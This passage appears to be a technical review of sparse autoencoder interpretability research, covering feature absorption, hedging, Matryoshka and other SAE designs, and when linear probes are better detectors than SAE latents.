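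They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the passages were fair tests, human raters compared 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% of passages that activated the latent. So about 6% of the latents that looked highly interpretable had serious gaps. This figure excludes latents that fire rarely or need a long context, which together made up most of the SAE.

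Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. Low sensitivity shows that a latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept, but attributing those failures to absorption requires finding the latent that fires instead. High sensitivity doesn't rule out absorption either. If an absorbed subtype makes up 2% of a concept, ten randomly chosen examples will include none of it about 82% of the time. The new passages are also written to resemble ones on which the latent fired, so absorbed subtypes are probably even rarer among them.

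### When a latent is silent for another reason

In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the highest scores on an input can be active. A latent can therefore fall silent because others narrowly outrank it, even if none of them represents its concept. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this in GPT-2 by having GPT-4o paraphrase texts and checking whether the same latents stayed active. They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, and measured sensitivity for relatively rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

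| Active latents allowed (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Width made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved as k increased, so it would not have revealed the problem.

Increasing k adds latents that are barely strong enough to be active, and a small change in wording can make them inactive again. In the SAEs with the highest k and greatest width, the one-eighth of active latents closest to the cutoff became inactive after paraphrasing 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth farthest from it. Some of the latents that became inactive had fallen out of the top k, while others stayed in it but had a score of zero or below, which the SAE also treats as inactive.

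These numbers don't measure how often latents fail to track concepts. Huang and colleagues point out that some latents may track wording that a paraphrase is supposed to change. They also averaged each text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, whereas people interpreting latents usually look at individual tokens.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend: average sensitivity rose slightly as more latents were active. One likely reason is that they modelled their new passages mostly on each latent's strongest examples, which are far from any cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues included activations barely strong enough to count. If this explains the difference, both results could be right, because a higher k may make strong activations slightly more dependable while adding many unreliable weak ones.

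When a TopK latent is unexpectedly inactive, a pre-cutoff score just below that of the last latent selected suggests that it narrowly missed the cutoff. To establish absorption, a researcher still has to find another active latent that supplies the missing direction and show that ablating that latent changes the model's answer.

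## Choosing a sparse autoencoder or a probe when missed cases matter

A linear probe trained on labelled examples is usually better than an SAE latent for detecting a known concept. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for, or have no labels for them. In those cases, the amount of absorption can differ several-fold between SAEs, but each way of reducing it has a drawback.

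### Width and L0

The simplest way to reduce absorption is to use a narrower SAE. If an SAE has no latent for "short", no such latent can absorb "starts with S". But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault in narrow SAEs. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, training mixes them into one latent.

The simplest example is an SAE with a single latent, trained on artificial activations. A parent feature was present in 25% of the activations, and a child feature appeared in a fifth of those, only alongside the parent. The trained latent's encoder and decoder both included the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight, whereas a clean latent would represent only the parent.

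A latent can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the child into the parent's direction. Suppose the latent uses one direction of length one for both its encoder and its decoder, with no offsets. If that direction is the pure parent, the average squared error is 0.050, all of it from the missing child. The direction with the lowest error has 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent, and its error is 0.038. The latent now adds a little of the child when the child is absent, but this adds less error than omitting the child every time it occurs. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

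Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When the second feature could occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first, the single latent mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty. A penalty 100 times stronger prevented the mixing. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the features without mixing them.

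| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship between features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on weights | Encoder and decoder differ | Encoder and decoder change alike |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |

Hedging on a hierarchy is less serious when missed cases matter. In the toy example, the latent still fires on every input that contains the parent, although its impure direction would make edits less precise. Negative mixing is more worrying because it weakens the latent on true cases that also contain the other feature.

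Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, adding 64 latents to each and continuing training. They compared the original latents' decoder columns with those in a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's column should change along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the change expected from random directions. Absorption doesn't distort this measure, because it doesn't change the parent's decoder column.

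They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but every SAE showed some. L0 had a much smaller effect on hedging than width did. In a separate case study, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on HTML code that loads stylesheets, and the old latent that changed most in the opposite direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to load stylesheets.

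These measurements don't put hedging and absorption on a common scale, so they can't show which width is best. But they suggest that going below about 4,096 latents to avoid absorption is a bad tradeoff.

Raising L0 also tends to reduce absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their tests. The main drawbacks are more false positives and, in TopK SAEs, more latents that activate just strongly enough to be kept. The benefit may also depend on the model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the opposite trend in GPT-2 BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 latents, where average first-letter absorption rose from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at 240. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, a third as many as Gemma-2-2B's, so an L0 of 240 may be too high for that model.

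### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps the large width but changes what training rewards. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation without help from later ones. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents, with nested groups made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the reconstruction loss is

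loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where m runs over the five sizes. The SAE uses BatchTopK, and a further term in the loss discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the full reconstruction can still be perfect, because the "short" latent can supply the first-letter information. But the smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent, so it loses that information and its error rises.

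The toy model used to prove that sparsity causes absorption shows how strong this effect is. Put the main latent in an inner group by itself, and apply an L1 penalty to both the inner group and the full SAE. The terms of the loss that depend on the amount of absorption, δ, are then

p₁₁(δ² − 2λδ)

This is lowest at δ = λ, which was 0.00003 in the toy experiments, compared with δ = 1 for an ordinary SAE.

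The protection depends on where the latents fall in the order. If the parent's and child's latents are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, so the original incentive to absorb remains.

Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" latent had absorbed that case. Someone reading the wider SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its female-words latent still fired on both names.

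On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. For most interpretation work, this is a small price for a tenfold reduction in absorption.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.), a broader comparison of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, also favours Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best absorption scores. The basic ReLU design had the worst. Across the whole benchmark, Matryoshka's advantage was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often disappeared above that. Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to absorption. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK ranked first of the seven for reconstruction and Matryoshka ranked fifth.

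The advantage doesn't hold for every model. In the GPT-2 experiments at 24,576 latents, Matryoshka SAEs absorbed more first letters than BatchTopK SAEs at all three values of L0 tested. At an L0 of 120, the averages were 37.5% for Matryoshka and 25.3% for BatchTopK. The scoring settings differed from those in SAEBench but were the same for both designs, so they can't explain the reversal. Anyone using a different model should therefore test the SAE they intend to use.

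Bussmann and colleagues conclude that faults such as absorption are artefacts of short-sighted training objectives, not fundamental limits of SAEs. But Chanin and colleagues argue in the hedging paper that nesting trades absorption for hedging, because the inner groups have to work as narrow SAEs and so hedge like them. The smallest group in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, within the range where hedging was severe.

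They propose giving a Matryoshka SAE's inner reconstructions less weight. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child feature into the main latent's encoder, while hedging puts in a positive amount, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, weighting the inner reconstruction at 0.25 gave nearly clean latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained ten SAEs at each setting. Giving each group three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. But they found that one set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

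The Matryoshka objective removed most of the absorption on Gemma-2-2B, so absorption is not inherent to SAEs. But this objective also rewards mixing features, in a different way, and no one has yet found an objective that avoids both problems. A Matryoshka SAE is still the better starting point if missed cases matter more than clean directions.

### Other changes to training

One proposed remedy is to tie the weights, forcing each latent's encoder row to equal its decoder column. This rules out every solution in the toy model's family of weights except the clean one at δ = 0, but other solutions with gaps remain possible. If f₁ is the parent and f₂ is the child, tied latents with directions (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 reconstruct every input perfectly, yet the first is inactive whenever the child is present. This solution has a lower L1 penalty than the clean one if the child is present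 in more than about 41% of the parent's cases.

Tying the encoder and decoder weights should therefore work best against absorption by rare child features, such as those for individual words. It doesn't prevent hedging, which also appeared in the hedging paper's calculations for a tied SAE with one latent. Tying also stops the encoder from compensating for overlap between unrelated features, and real models are likely to have such overlap.

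**Masking.** Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace each token with "..." with probability 0.3 before the language model reads the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They hoped that disrupting the usual combinations of tokens would discourage absorption. They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. For Gemma-2-2B, with scores converted so that lower is better, absorption changed as follows:

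| L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 160 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On the larger model, masking helped only in the sparser SAEs, but on the smaller Pythia-160M it helped at all four values of L0. It made reconstruction only slightly worse. It is unclear why masking works, because hiding neighbouring tokens can't separate "short" from "starts with S" when the word starts with S in any context.

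**Penalties on similar latents.** An absorbing latent's decoder column partly overlaps with the main latent's. OrtSAE, a 2025 design by Korznikov and colleagues, penalizes such overlap directly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also take into account how strongly the latents fire. For each latent i, their method finds the latent j with the most similar decoder column and adds a penalty proportional to

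ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity between the two columns, or zero if that is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch. Pairs of unrelated latents with nearly perpendicular columns incur almost no penalty. Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each design on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100:

| Design | Absorption score, with 95% interval | Preservation of model output (1 is perfect) |
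|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 |

Matryoshka absorbed less than C²R in this comparison by Jin and colleagues' own figures, although they describe C²R as the best on absorption. Matryoshka also absorbed less on Llama-3-8B, while C²R did better on Qwen3-8B. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because their intervals overlap. C²R is most attractive when reconstruction matters a lot, since it reduced absorption by about two-thirds without making reconstruction worse. It adds little training time because it searches for similar latents in blocks and only at every fifth step. A possible drawback is that the penalty would push latents apart even if they represent distinct features that really have similar directions.

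**Reusing latents.** Latents also vary between training runs, so someone who has checked a latent for gaps may have to repeat the check with the next SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly retrain a Matryoshka SAE while keeping the encoder directions of the latents that most affect the model's next-token predictions. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, they had a core of 197 latents to reuse in new SAEs. Freezing an encoder direction should prevent training from adding new exceptions to it, but it would also preserve existing ones.

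### Groups of latents and concepts beyond spelling

Some concepts may need more than one direction to represent. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, activations for the months form a ring. An ordinary SAE covers such a ring with many latents, each responding to part of it. The subspace SAEs in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* instead switch latents on and off in groups, so one group can represent the whole ring. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active at a time.

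The paper also extends absorption testing to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. It uses natural occurrences of the words, and a linear probe for each family plays the same role as the probe for a first letter. At an L0 of 120, the results on GPT-2 were:

| Design | Average first-letter absorption | Average family absorption |
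|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% |
| Subspace | 11.3% | 23.9% |

For the three ordinary designs, absorption was worse on the families than on first letters. This is good evidence that absorption isn't limited to spelling, though the test doesn't check whether the model uses what the absorbing latents supply. The family results are also noisy. The TopK average had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three seeds.

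The family comparison favours subspace SAEs in one respect, because it scores a group of six latents as a single unit but scores ordinary latents one at a time. A group can stay active while different latents in it respond to different animals. In a narrower search over group sizes, family absorption rose to 43.4% with groups of two. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores individual latents in every design, and subspace SAEs still did best at this L0. At an L0 of 60, however, BatchTopK had slightly less first-letter absorption.

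Groups are also harder to interpret. When a "months" group is active, someone has to read the values inside it to tell which month is present. A classifier using six latents from one group identified the family member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary design. But automated interpretability was 83.2%, compared with 86.3–88.4% for the other designs, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Subspace SAEs are therefore a reasonable choice for detecting a broad family, but less convenient for giving every unit a short label.

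### When to use a probe

Two comparisons published in 2025 cast doubt on SAEs as detectors. As Chanin and colleagues recount in the hedging paper, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple linear probes outperformed SAEs even with very few training examples. This held on data that resembled the training set and on data that didn't. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour.

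Better SAE training has narrowed the gap between SAEs and probes but has not closed it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking during SAE training improved the average score by 1.5 points on Pythia-160M and 2.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the models' raw activations still did better.

Training a probe penalizes each labelled case that it misses, whereas training an SAE can reward a latent for missing cases that another latent covers. A probe can also use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Absorption and hedging may explain part of the difference between probes and SAEs, but these comparisons don't show how much.

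A probe is the better detector when the concept is known in advance and the labels cover its important subtypes. To monitor a model for deception, for example, one could label varied examples of deception and honest text, then hold out whole types of deception from training to see whether the probe catches them. A probe trained only on lies about facts may miss misleading omissions, and testing it on more lies about facts wouldn't reveal this. Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a writing style.

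SAEs remain useful for exploring what a model represents, including concepts that nobody thought to label. They can also improve a probe's training data. If a general latent misses some cases, the specific latents that fire on them may point to subtypes that the labels should include. A probe trained on the improved labels can then detect the concept.

Reading neurons directly would avoid training an SAE, but one would still have to measure a neuron's recall before using it as a detector. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which doesn't show how many of a concept's cases a neuron detects.
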